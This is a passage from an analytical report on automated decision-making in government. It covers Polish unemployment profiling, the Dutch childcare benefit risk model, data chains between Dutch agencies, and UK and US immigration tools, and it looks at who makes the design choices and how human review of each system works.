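| Joanna | 20 | 10 | 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 | Profile II | Profile II |
| Ewa | 30 | 16 | 30 + 2 × 16 = 62 | Profile III | Profile II |

If nobody else changes profile, the office now has three people in profile I, fourteen in profile II and three in profile III, or 15%, 70% and 15%. Ewa's circumstances haven't changed, but she can apply for training that was closed to her the day before, and she can also lose her entitlements for not cooperating. The ministry could also have moved her without changing the cut-offs. If it had lowered the coefficient for readiness from 2 to 1.75, her score would have fallen to 58.

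The real change was much larger. Moving from 20–60–20 to 15–70–15 means reclassifying at least one person in ten, and the ministry estimated just over 10 percent, or "hundreds of thousands of people".

The ministry missed its target by a long way. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, at the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, profile I held about 2 percent of unemployed people, profile II between 63 and 68 percent, and profile III between 29 and 35 percent. Profile III, the group with almost no access to help, was about twice as large as the designers had planned. They had fitted the cut-offs to data from the pilot and the first five months, and the answers that caseworkers entered later were evidently different. So the hidden target is good evidence of what the ministry intended, but the designers did not fully control the result.

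### What the courts objected to

In a 2015 case about the Polish system, a man complained that his adviser had fitted his answers to the options on the screen, and he refused to cooperate because "the answers are not mine". A court in Poznań found that he had persistently refused to answer questions and upheld the decision to end his status as unemployed.

A woman had more success in the same court a year later. The office had refused her a grant to continue her education because it had put her in profile III four months earlier. The judges set the refusal aside. They held that an office could not just apply the software mechanically or rely on a single standard questionnaire, and had to assess her individual needs and abilities as a whole. This is close to what the statute already required. The ruling helped one applicant but did not change the formula.

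A challenge by the Polish ombudsman ended the system. In June 2018 the constitutional court unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister decide how profiling worked (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018). The constitution requires parliament itself to specify what information people must give the state about themselves, but parliament had left that to a regulation. The judges also noted that the draft regulation shown to members of parliament in November 2013 differed considerably from the one the ministry sent out for consultation about six weeks later. They thought members might not have known how the minister would use the power they were voting on.

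The provision was to lapse twelve months after publication of the judgment, and the government withdrew profiling in 2019. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had meanwhile criticised excluding people in profile III from help as discriminatory. The constitutional objection was fairly narrow. Parliament could have met it by moving the list of personal data into the statute, without changing the points, the cut-offs or the target shares. The court also accepted that unemployed people had no separate right of appeal against their profile.

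### Officials or software developers

Zouridis and colleagues argue that discretion in large agencies has moved to software developers and data analysts. One of their examples is the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, which had given a small group of developers a separate building and the freedom to come up with new applications. The group could not approve its own ideas, but in practice it steered much of the agency's software development. More generally, Zouridis and colleagues think IT developers decide which databases to connect, which data to use and which loopholes in the law to tolerate. They also describe analysts at the Dutch tax authority who search for patterns that suggest fraud or identify taxpayers who need little checking.

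In Poland, by contrast, officials made most of the important choices. The ministry formed a team from its labour market department and eight employment offices, including some frontline staff. The team wrote the questions, the possible answers and the first scores, mostly by "brainstorming" and argument. A statistician joined only later, to make the questionnaire more reliable and to adjust the formula until it produced the shares the ministry wanted.

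The team had a first version of the algorithm, with scores, on 31 January 2013, before there was a law to translate. The ministry published its draft statute six months later, and parliament passed it in March 2014. One member of the team recalled working "a bit in the dark" because the draft was "top secret". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the algorithm shaped the legal criteria more than they shaped it.

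The officials also had reasons to depart from the law. The ministry could not get more money for training and subsidised jobs, so it looked for a less visible way to reduce the number of people with a claim to them. It also wanted some control over local offices. The offices were short of staff, and the local officials on the team believed that many people registered only for the health insurance. The ministry had tried to break the link between registration and insurance, but the finance ministry had not agreed. Some interviewees openly described the algorithm as a way around bad law. Neither Hildebrandt's account of what gets lost between languages nor Bench-Capon and Coenen's method of checking the program against its source really covers designers who do not want the program to match the law.

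The Polish evidence on who made the choices is more direct, because it includes successive drafts and the recollections of people who were present. Zouridis and colleagues infer the developers' influence from how the agencies organise their work. They also note that a minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application, and call for more research on what happens between managers and IT staff. However, Poland is a single case, with a formula simple enough for officials to write without much technical help. The Polish system was also new, so somebody had to decide the basic criteria. The Dutch agencies had decided theirs long before and were making many small changes to old systems, and few people outside the IT department would understand or notice those changes.

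Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a system designer. The original 2002 article included legal and policy staff, and by that definition the Polish officials were designers too. The Polish study then supports the claim that designers took over discretion from caseworkers, and contradicts only the narrower claim that these designers are mainly technical people.

The statistician may also have had more influence than the role suggests. Officials set the size of each group, but the statistical work helped determine who was in it, because making the questionnaire more reliable meant changing the points that placed people above or below a cut-off. If a person with no foreign languages ended up in profile III partly because 7 points gave a better alpha than 3 would have, then a technical decision kept that person from getting access to training.

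Who makes the choices is less clear when an agency buys its software from a company. The Polish ministry decided against using outside firms, probably to save money, so its case offers no comparison. Zouridis and colleagues cite Australian research finding that outsourcing and automated job classification together made income support less tailored to individuals. That finding concerns the service people received and does not establish whether officials or contractors chose the criteria. A ministry could presumably dictate the shares to a contractor as easily as to its own statistician, but the contractor would gain discretion over whatever the ministry did not specify.

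### Trained models and language models

The Polish designers had to give every answer a number because their software could not weigh "needs" in any other way. Newer techniques do not have this limitation, so they extend automation to laws that seemed to require an official.

Training a model sets its weights from past cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur mention experiments with artificial intelligence at the Flemish employment service and the French family benefits fund. In Poland, such a model might have estimated each person's chance of still being unemployed after a year. Its weights would probably have been better than the 7 points given for speaking no foreign language, and the ministry could have compared its estimates with what later happened. But the statute was about needs, and a risk of unemployment is not the same as a need for training. Someone would still have had to decide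 to use risk in place of need and to set the cut-offs, and the ministry could have set them to produce a 20–60–20 split.

Trained models are also harder to keep consistent with the law. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite the legal scholar Suksi, who warns that one cannot write a new statute or judgment directly into a machine-learning system. After the Poznań ruling, the ministry could in principle have changed the questionnaire the same week. A model trained on the offices' earlier decisions would have kept reproducing them until someone retrained it or overrode its results.

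A language model can start from the words of the statute. An agency could give it the provision on "appropriate" help, the interview notes and a description of the available programmes, and ask which profile fits. The model would not need a list of 23 obstacles, and could take into account that someone was homeless or had a criminal record. With this kind of software, an agency is no longer limited to automating conditional rules and can automate goal-oriented ones too. The model could even produce something that looks like the all-round assessment the Poznań judges wanted.

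The designers' choices would then be in the model's instructions. An instruction to recommend expensive programmes "sparingly" would have much the same effect as the hidden target, but without a number that a court or a journalist could find. If the instructions only repeated the statute, the meaning of "appropriate" would depend on how the model had been trained, and possibly nobody at the agency would have chosen that meaning or be able to state it. The supplier could also change it for every office in the country at once by releasing a new version of the model.

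Bench-Capon and Coenen's method offers little help here, because a language model has no separate code for each section of the law. It can give reasons and cite the right section, but these may not reflect how it reached its answer. A lawyer could still test it with sample cases. For example, the agency could run the same thousand files through the old and new versions and count how many people changed profile. This would reveal a shift like Ewa's, but not which reading of the law caused it.

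Zouridis and colleagues expected artificial intelligence to replace the software engineers and data analysts in turn. It may well take over much of the coding and the search for patterns. But officials at the Polish ministry, not programmers, decided that 60 percent of unemployed people should get the full range of help, and that wanting health insurance should count against them. The officials based those choices on a budget and a view of the unemployed, and they could give both to a language model in a few sentences.

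## Which cases reach an official, and who can correct the data

Once an agency has turned the law into decision rules, the computer decides most cases and passes the rest to staff. Other agencies have usually supplied most of the facts in these files. Both the selection of cases and the reliance on outside data limit what an official can do for the citizen, even if the law gives that official full power to decide.

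### How the computer divides the work

In 2015 and 2016 the Dutch legal scholar Marlies van Eck studied two agencies that automate most of their decisions, the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays child benefit, and the tax authority. Zouridis and colleagues reported her figures in 2020. The SVB decided 77 percent of child benefit applications automatically in 2014, and the tax authority did the same for about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns it received each year.

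The other 23 percent of child benefit applications went to staff. A risk rule had marked some as possible fraud. For others, the databases did not hold enough information, for example because the child was born abroad. Some situations were so rare that writing software for them would have cost too much. The SVB prepares the application from the municipality's record of the birth, and most parents only have to confirm it, but an official investigates if a parent says the data are wrong (van Eck, 2019, *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection*). After the first decision, the computer does almost everything until the child turns 18. It changes the amount when the child turns 6 and 12, and parents get a formal decision on the change only if they ask for one.

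The SVB now makes 90 percent of its child benefit decisions fully automatically, according to the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, though this may not count the same decisions as the 2014 figure. The SVB's *Algorithms and child benefit* argues that handling fewer cases manually saves money and gives staff more time for individual cases where necessary. According to the register's entry, the outcome is the same whether a human or an algorithm assesses a case, because both follow the law.

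That is true only if the databases contain everything that matters under the law. Van Eck found that both agencies unlawfully failed to consider relevant information they did not have, such as personal circumstances with legal consequences. An official who calls a parent might learn about these, but the program does not look for them.

At the tax authority, risk rules set aside about a tenth of returns, or some 1.1 million a year, for manual handling. But van Eck found that the authority narrowed this list again, mostly by fraud risk, so officials examined fewer than 10 percent of returns. Selecting by fraud risk directs officials' attention to people who may be paying too little, and is unlikely to pick out someone who forgets a deduction and pays too much.

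### How the childcare benefit model chose its files

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a statistical model to select applications for rent benefit and childcare benefit. The model became notorious because of the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the Dutch government. The authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most of the families had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected, according to Amnesty International (2021) in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*.

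In a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, the finance ministry explained how the model worked (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran the model every month, shortly before paying benefits. It had already drafted a decision for each application, and the model scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

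Each month the office selected the highest-scoring applications for an official to check, and it selected fewer when it had fewer staff available. No fixed score triggered a check, so whether a parent faced one depended partly on other people's scores and on how busy the office was. The office left out applications in which nothing had changed and those it had checked recently.

Officials and data specialists chose most of the risk indicators in 2013. According to the record of a hearing in the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, the office also hired a manager from the consultancy Deloitte to develop the model further between 2013 and 2016. The model calculated the indicators' weights by comparing thousands of applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, the indicators included income, existing benefit debts, having no partner, and the distance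 between the home and the childcare. Parents who paid only a small part of the childcare costs often got a higher score because staff had found more errors in such applications.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office included it partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and because staff thought that foreign applicants made more mistakes. The indicator lost its predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications by foreigners, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. In a later letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) disclosed that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. The stated purpose of that indicator was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

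In November 2019 an advisory committee asked who had the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of that year. City residents, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with an income below 20,000 euros were all over-represented. This was partly because people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias in the model. The office had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and yield, but had hardly considered which people the model was selecting.

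### What the reviewing officials knew

An official examined every application the model selected and made the decision, so the model itself did not stop or reduce anyone's benefit. But according to the ministry's letter of 26 November, these officials did not know an application's score or why it had been selected.

Hiding the score has a benefit, because an official who does not know it cannot simply defer to it. But the reason was hidden too, so officials could not concentrate on whatever had made the application look wrong. They checked it against all the legal conditions and asked for whatever evidence they thought necessary, sometimes complete records for a long period. They also could not tell the parent what had caused the check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing "were often met with silence".

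The benefits office tried a different approach in September 2021, in a pilot with 500 rent benefit applications. One of the new indicators was a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which could mean that the applicant did not know which amount to enter. The official knew this was why the application had been selected for review, and told the applicant. An official who knows the reason can ask a specific question and perhaps settle the matter in one telephone call.

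It is also unclear how well the office kept the scores from its staff. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in April 2022 that a screening team had added scores to its assessments of suspected abuse, and could share this information with fraud teams and the officials who reviewed applications. So at least some reviewers may have seen a score. The ministry also had to correct its December 2021 statement that the benefits office did not use the model in one group of fraud investigations.

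### What happened to the families

A parent with a new application had to wait until the review ended for the first payment, sometimes for several months. If the parent already received the benefit, the office kept paying the old amount but withheld any increase. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives the results for 26,054 childcare selections between 2014 and 2019. Benefits stopped in 39 percent. Officials lowered the amount in 24 percent, left it unchanged in 30 percent and raised it in 7 percent.

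Until October 2019 the benefits office applied the law very strictly, so these figures do not show that the model was right about 63 percent of the applications. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of the required contribution, an official could treat the entire application as unjustified and reclaim the whole benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) acknowledged this in a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, dated 8 December. The average childcare benefit before review was almost 10,000 euros, so a parent who was a few hundred euros short could owe many times the shortfall.

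Poor administration made this worse. The office lost documents that parents had sent, then corrected their benefits because the documents were missing. By law, it had to send a reminder to anyone who did not fully answer a request for information, and could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In some procedures it sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time. In 6,699 of the childcare cases in which the benefit was stopped, officials had asked for information but sent no reminder. Some of those parents may have answered in full, so that no reminder was required.

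Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a payment plan based on their income. The office refused parents it had labelled "intent or gross negligence", a label it applied after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections. For some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label. Parents without a plan could face forced collection and fall below the subsistence level, and the tax authority sometimes refused to cooperate in settling their debts.

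Going to court often did not help either. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, had sided with the tax office against some of the parents. The judges accepted the staff's strict interpretation of the law and were not reviewing a score.

Officials' rulings also affected later applicants, because the office used them as new training examples. If an official stopped a benefit over a small gap, or because the office had lost a payslip, the model was presumably trained on that case as an example of an incorrect application. People with similar characteristics could then get higher scores. The harsh law and the poor administration could therefore influence later selections, even though they came into play after the model had selected a case.

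### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International presents the false accusations as a result of racial profiling in the model's design. Bouwmeester (2023) similarly blames a policy built around a risk-detection algorithm, and estimates that the tax authority wrongly took some 26,000 people for deliberate frauds. The model appears to have played a smaller part, judging by the benefits office's own figures. It selected about 80,000 people between 2014 and 2019, and by early 2024 the authorities had recognised some 5,400 of them as victims of the scandal, about a fifth of Bouwmeester's estimate. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, and the office had no complete data for 2013, but most victims seem to have come to the office's attention in other ways.

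Cases could also reach an official in several other ways. One team investigated childcare providers suspected of helping parents to abuse the system, and the office could then review the parents who used those providers. The office also checked applications that claimed especially high amounts. It kept a watch list of people whose applications and changes all went to an official for a long time. Staff put people on the list by hand, and the ministry could not explain why they had added some people from the office's fraud register and not others.

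*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), by the benefits office (now called Dienst Toeslagen), offers the most direct comparison. Staff compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that the office had selected because the benefit was high. Officials treated the two groups in much the same way, but when parents had not fully answered a request for information, officials sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model-selected group and only 14 of 197 in the high-benefit group. They telephoned someone about 96 of the model-selected files and 77 of the others.

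The model's group did worse in one respect. After the review, officials marked 233 of these parents for "deviating treatment", compared with 186 in the other group. The mark automatically sent any later application or change to an official. The instructions did not say clearly when to use it, so officials used their own discretion to decide which cases their colleagues would see in future. The office has since deleted all marks more than a year old and tightened the rules.

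The researchers drew equal numbers of stopped, lowered, unchanged and raised benefits from both groups, so they could not find out whether benefits were stopped more often when the model had picked the parent. They also did not ask whether any decision was correct. Two outside professors checked the method, but Dienst Toeslagen was still investigating itself. The study does show fairly well that being picked by the model did not lead officials to treat parents more harshly, since they were about equally harsh to parents picked in another way.

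The model still mattered because it selected disproportionately many single, poor and foreign applicants for reviews that could cost a family 10,000 euros over a small mistake. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister in December 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht*, published in February 2024 by the parliamentary inquiry committee (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening), went further. It found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

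During the scandal, parents whose applications this office processed automatically were generally better off than those whose applications went to an official, which makes it hard to see human review as a protection against the computer. The office selected as many files as its staff could handle, so hiring more reviewers would have led to more reviews. Better reviewers would have helped only if the office had also let them overlook a small gap.

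The benefits office permanently stopped using the model in July 2020, but automatic selection remains common. Amnesty International (2026) mentions risk profiling in Danish benefit fraud investigations and in French decisions on residence permits. Fortune (2024) reports that the Danish benefits agency has used about 60 algorithms to look for fraud. Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, considers risk selection unavoidable because it receives too many applications and changes to check them all by hand. In late 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefit.

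### One income figure and the agencies that use it

Whether software or a person decides a case, the facts often come from elsewhere. In an invented example, Marieke's employer accidentally enters a 2,000-euro bonus twice. The payroll software, which a private company wrote to the tax authority's specifications, calculates the tax on the wrong amount. The data go to the Employee Insurance Agency, which passes them to the tax authority. The authority uses them to fill in Marieke's tax return before she sees it.

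Marieke should now check the return, but she trusts the figure and signs. The tax authority's computer issues the assessment, which also determines her official income. That income goes into a national database that other agencies can consult. The benefits office later uses it to calculate her rent benefit, and she receives less than she should. An official there may believe her when she shows her payslips, but if the law requires the agency to use the official income, the official can't use the correct amount instead.

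Marieke has to go back to the tax authority instead. She can object to the assessment within six weeks, but she may not notice the mistake until her rent benefit falls. Tax law offers ways to change an assessment later, but van Eck describes them as not very easy to understand, and nobody can correct the mistake immediately over the telephone. Van Eck found that the tax authority's highly specialised staff neither oversee the entire process nor see it from the citizen's point of view.

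Some people had even less chance to catch the error. About 3.5 million people in the Netherlands paid wage tax but did not have to file a return. The tax authority determined their official income without asking them to check anything and without issuing a decision they could object to. They could challenge the figure only when another agency used it in a decision.

Suppose Marieke's objection succeeds. Legally, a decision annulled by a court never existed, and everything that followed from it should be recalculated. Computer systems do this poorly. In the systems that van Eck studied, an agency could record a decision as a two-digit code. If it later withdrew the decision, it could not delete the code, only add a note that it was wrong. Other agencies may hesitate to reopen their own decisions because they fear unforeseen consequences in their systems. Van Eck and colleagues conclude that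 a successful objection does not undo all the harm from an automated decision that other agencies have used.

One wrong figure can also affect several benefits at once, and no agency systematically considers the combined effect of these decisions on one person. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data with benefit records, also depended on one agency using income data from another.

An agency can use other agencies' data without being bound by them, as the SVB does. Parents can correct the data on their child benefit application, and the SVB's telephone teams have the authority and software to solve many problems during the call. Child benefit is an easier case because it does not depend on income, but the difference is also partly due to design, since the SVB gave its frontline staff the means to change a record.

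Van Eck's in-depth study of two processes shows how errors spread through a chain of agencies, but not how often this happens. Figures from the British border give an idea of how many wrong records an agency can have without noticing.

### The Helios system at the British border

On 2 October 2024 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, replaced the information system that border officers use to check travellers against watch lists. In the old system, a dedicated team corrected inaccurate records in real time. The new system, Helios, combines records owned by different organisations, and its users have to ask the owner of the original data to amend a record.

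This arrangement can work if users know whom to ask. On 25 November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office for launching Helios without a proper way to report errors. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), the Home Office had also told staff not to include personal information in their reports. The ICO found that this made it "virtually impossible" to supply the information needed to correct someone's record.

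In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the team that had made corrections in the old system, but that team could no longer change the records. The Home Office admitted that other staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

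The errors were therefore much more common than the 87 early requests suggested. The number of travellers they harmed is less clear. In its summary, the ICO states that inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for additional checks, but it gives no number, and elsewhere it says only that this could have happened. It also considered refusal of entry a possible consequence.

Other immigration software recommends what staff should do with a case, but Helios could cause harm just by giving them a wrong record. An officer might see from a traveller's documents that the system had the wrong person and let that traveller through. Unless the officer could also get the record corrected, the next officer would see the same warning.

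## How the review step is built: immigration enforcement

Helios gives border officers a record and leaves the next step to them. Another Home Office system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends a next step, and an official accepts or rejects it. IPIC covers people liable to detention and removal from the UK. The Home Office relies on the official to reject wrong recommendations. How well that works depends partly on what the official sees and how much work each choice involves.

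Most of what the public knows about this review comes from heavily redacted training manuals that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. Privacy International, a campaign group, gives the fullest account of them in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), where it asks the data protection regulator to act against the system. The group is arguing a case, but it cites pages of the manuals for most of what it describes.

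### How IPIC produces a recommendation

The Home Office began testing the system in 2016 with three "business rules" and has added others since 2019. Each rule is a set of conditions that includes some people and excludes others. In a reply printed in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that a rule first selects the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the pool, and IPIC returns the results in order of priority.

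The conditions can draw on a person's nationality, address, travel history, criminal record, health markers, associates and data from electronic tags. IPIC applies fixed rules and was not trained on past cases. The Home Office has refused to disclose the rules, arguing that people could use them to make their cases look unimportant. The regulator upheld that refusal in November 2024.

Different teams use different rules. Some rules identify people to prepare for removal, people who have absconded, or EU citizens whose applications to stay after Brexit failed. Others recommend that people report to the Home Office digitally, or that their details be passed to bodies such as the health service, which may then charge them for treatment. In reply to an inspection in 2018 and 2019, the Home Office also listed "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they come to a reporting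 centre.

A user with "manager" access in IPIC, which is a level of access and not a rank, sets up a group of caseworkers for one type of action and assigns recommendations to it. In several versions, filters such as age, nationality, reporting date and location determine which case a caseworker sees next. The Home Office's equality assessment mentions using these filters to find people for charter flights. If a manager has filtered for one nationality because a flight is leaving for that country, the caseworker can reject individual passengers, but the decision to look for people of that nationality has already been made.

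### Accepting and rejecting

In a hypothetical case, IPIC recommends a man called Daniel for a step towards removal. The caseworker opens his case and finds tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. Under the manual for this set of rules, the caseworker must also check the Home Office's main casework databases and then judge whether IPIC has "appropriately recommended" him. In one database, the caseworker finds a recent letter from Daniel's doctor that IPIC has not taken into account.

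The caseworker can still accept the recommendation without explaining why. To reject it, the caseworker must choose an answer to "why do you want to reject this case" from a menu. The Home Office has blacked out all the answers except "reason not listed". The caseworker can also add a written explanation. The caseworker must also update the databases, or IPIC may recommend Daniel again.

| Choice | Explanation required | Work that follows | Time to change the choice |
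|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | Enter the action in the main casework system | 5 days |
| Reject | A reason from a menu, with optional comments | Update the databases so that the case does not return | 20 days |
| Put on hold | A reason from a menu | Accept or reject later | No limit |

In most versions, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must give a reason but doesn't have to write anything. The rules for sharing data with other agencies are stricter, because a caseworker whose reason is not listed apparently has to write it out.

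Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls these differences "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny. The difference in explanation is probably more important, because a caseworker who rejects leaves a reason that a manager can question, while one who accepts doesn't have to explain the choice. The time limits are harder to interpret. Caseworkers have longer to reverse a rejection, which would put the person back in line for enforcement, than to reverse an acceptance, but this may be because the Home Office wants to proceed with the cases it has accepted. It is also unclear which choice takes longer overall, since both involve work in another database.

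The Home Office tells staff that it collects reasons for rejections to help find faults in the rules and the data. This is sensible, and many agencies in earlier sections had no such channel from caseworkers to designers. But it only catches errors that a caseworker notices. If another caseworker had missed the doctor's letter and accepted, the designers would have had no sign that the rule did not account for it.

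The manuals give little guidance on how to review recommendations. For people who report digitally, the instructions are little more than to check the personal details and accept the recommendation only if it was appropriate. Privacy International found no guidance in the manual for reporting centres on how to carry out the review, even though the rules it covers can recommend people for detention. The Home Office may have given staff other instructions, but the manual itself does not list the circumstances in which they should reject a recommendation.

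### Checks on the caseworkers

The rules for sharing data with other agencies include a second check. When caseworkers finish a batch, a manager samples both the accepted and the rejected cases and can reverse the decisions. Managers should also alert the team that maintains the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", though the manual gives no number. The Home Office told the regulator that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. This is consistent with the manual, since a run of rejections is a good sign of a faulty rule. But caseworkers who know that rejections attract attention may hesitate to reject more cases.

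These data-sharing rules also offer an example of protection that does not depend on the reviewer. In April 2018 the Home Office suspended the sanctions that follow from such sharing because of the Windrush scandal, in which it had treated long-settled residents, many of them from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants. It resumed them three months later with new safeguards. By January 2020 it was sharing data in bulk only about people born after 1 January 1989, because it was confident that it would have records for them. This protected older residents from bulk sharing whether or not a caseworker recognised their situation. It is unclear whether the restriction still applies.

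### The Home Office's defence and the missing figures

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations and that the caseworker always makes the final decision. It told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think are inappropriate, and that it checks a random sample of data from the rules every year. It also said that clicking "accept" does not by itself affect anyone, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system.

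The manuals support this last point. For example, after accepting a recommendation for digital reporting, a caseworker has to set the person up separately. That gives staff another chance to stop, but not necessarily another review, because someone who has accepted a recommendation may treat the remaining work as data entry.

Privacy International concedes that IPIC does not itself decide applications, bail or removal, but argues that IPIC's recommendations lead to such decisions, because a person recommended for detention is more likely to be detained. The Information Commissioner's Office accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC as a way of choosing which case to work on next. However, it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep documents secret, and did not examine how carefully caseworkers review IPIC's recommendations.

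The Home Office should be able to count how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations, which would help to settle the argument. IPIC records whether a caseworker accepted or rejected each recommendation, and when. It keeps the recommendations for at least five years, and managers can call up reports on a given rule for the past week, month or six months. But the disclosed manuals contain no acceptance rates, and the Home Office released only a redacted summary of its evaluation of the system. The manuals therefore show that rejecting a recommendation takes more explanation than accepting one, but not whether this has changed any caseworker's decision.

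Even an acceptance rate would be ambiguous. If caseworkers accepted 95 percent of recommendations, the rules might be very good, or the caseworkers might be accepting recommendations without checking them. To tell which, someone would have to re-examine a sample of accepted cases from the original files, or find out how many later ended in release, a successful appeal or an abandoned removal. Override rates in welfare have the same problem.

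The regulator could demand these figures, but has not published a finding. Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025 and asked for an order that the Home Office stop using IPIC and a related tool, or at least bring them into line with data protection law. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still listed only the filing and the legal claims. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October report for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, listed IPIC among the systems that the Home Office was trying out or using.

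### A form without the most lenient outcome

The complaint also covers a related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which concerns people who wear a GPS tag while on immigration bail. The Home Office has a legal duty to track foreign nationals who are liable to deportation, unless this would breach their human rights or be impractical. Its policy is to review each case every three months, and caseworkers used the tool for these reviews from 7 November 2022.

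The caseworker first collected information about the person's offences, health and compliance, such as how often the tag had run out of battery. After the caseworker entered an identification number, the form filled in the person's sentence and a "harm score" of up to 600. The score determined the minimum time the person had to be tracked. In one example from the Home Office's policy, a score of at least 400, which corresponds to a prison sentence of about six years, leads to 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on a handheld device. The handheld device also tracks the person around the clock, and the person has to scan a fingerprint several times a day.

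Privacy International found no sign that anyone reviewed the score itself. Caseworkers were told only to check that the minimum period had passed. The Home Office has not explained exactly how the tool calculated the score.

The caseworker then had to say whether the person was vulnerable, for example because of illness or past trauma. The caseworker could answer that the person was vulnerable but that this did not affect their ability to comply. If the caseworker thought the vulnerability justified a change of device, the form asked for confirmation that a sufficiently senior official had requested it. A caseworker could therefore decide alone to keep a sick person on an ankle tag, but needed a senior colleague to move that person off it on health grounds.

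The tool produced either a green result, which meant moving the person to a handheld device, or a red one, which meant keeping the ankle tag. It could not recommend ending the tracking, although the Home Office's instructions told caseworkers to consider that too. None of the three standard review forms covered that option either, and caseworkers who believed tracking should stop had no guidance on how to reach that decision.

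The tool also supplied the reasons. Its standard text for a change of device began with a reference to the person's offending and continued, "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned". A reader of the file would take this for the official's own judgment. Requiring caseworkers to explain their acceptances in IPIC would do little to correct the imbalance there if the software wrote the explanation.

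The Home Office has disclosed that it carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, or nearly 150 a week. It was using the tool in all such cases at the time. It did not say how many results were red or green, how often caseworkers disagreed, or how many people came off tracking altogether.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International doubts this. In May 2024 the Home Office told a law firm by letter that staff had entered a client's details into a "support tool" during a review. But the date of that review is blacked out in the public version, so it may have taken place before August 2023. In its January 2025 bail policy, the Home Office still states that decision makers "may have access to" such a tool, which shows that it had not ruled out using one.

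### The American detention tool

In 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced the Risk Classification Assessment across the country to help officers decide whether to detain people they had arrested. The program rated how likely a person was to abscond and how dangerous they were to the public, and could recommend detention or release. Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017. Officers could still override the program and release someone.

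They seldom did so in New York. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued the agency in 2020, found from the agency's records that the local office released about 47 percent of people rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 percent from then until September 2019. Officers could still see the low-risk ratings, which gave them a reason to release these people.

Removing one output may have contributed to this fall, but the new administration had also ordered ICE to detain more people, and officers might have done so whatever the software recommended. The percentages describe only final outcomes and do not distinguish officers' departures from the program's recommendations from supervisors' departures. They do show that a right to override can remain on paper after a policy change while almost nobody benefits from it.

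### Summaries of asylum interviews

Two newer Home Office tools give caseworkers information but make no recommendation. Asylum Case Summarisation turns asylum interview transcripts into summaries. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions and policy in the countries people have fled. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. All asylum decision makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026.

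The Home Office defends these tools much as it defends IPIC. A spokesperson told WIRED that "asylum decisions are made by trained caseworkers" and that the tools only help them find their way around interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The tools give caseworkers no recommendation to accept or reject, but asylum decisions often depend on whether the official believes the applicant, and a summary can affect that belief without mentioning credibility.

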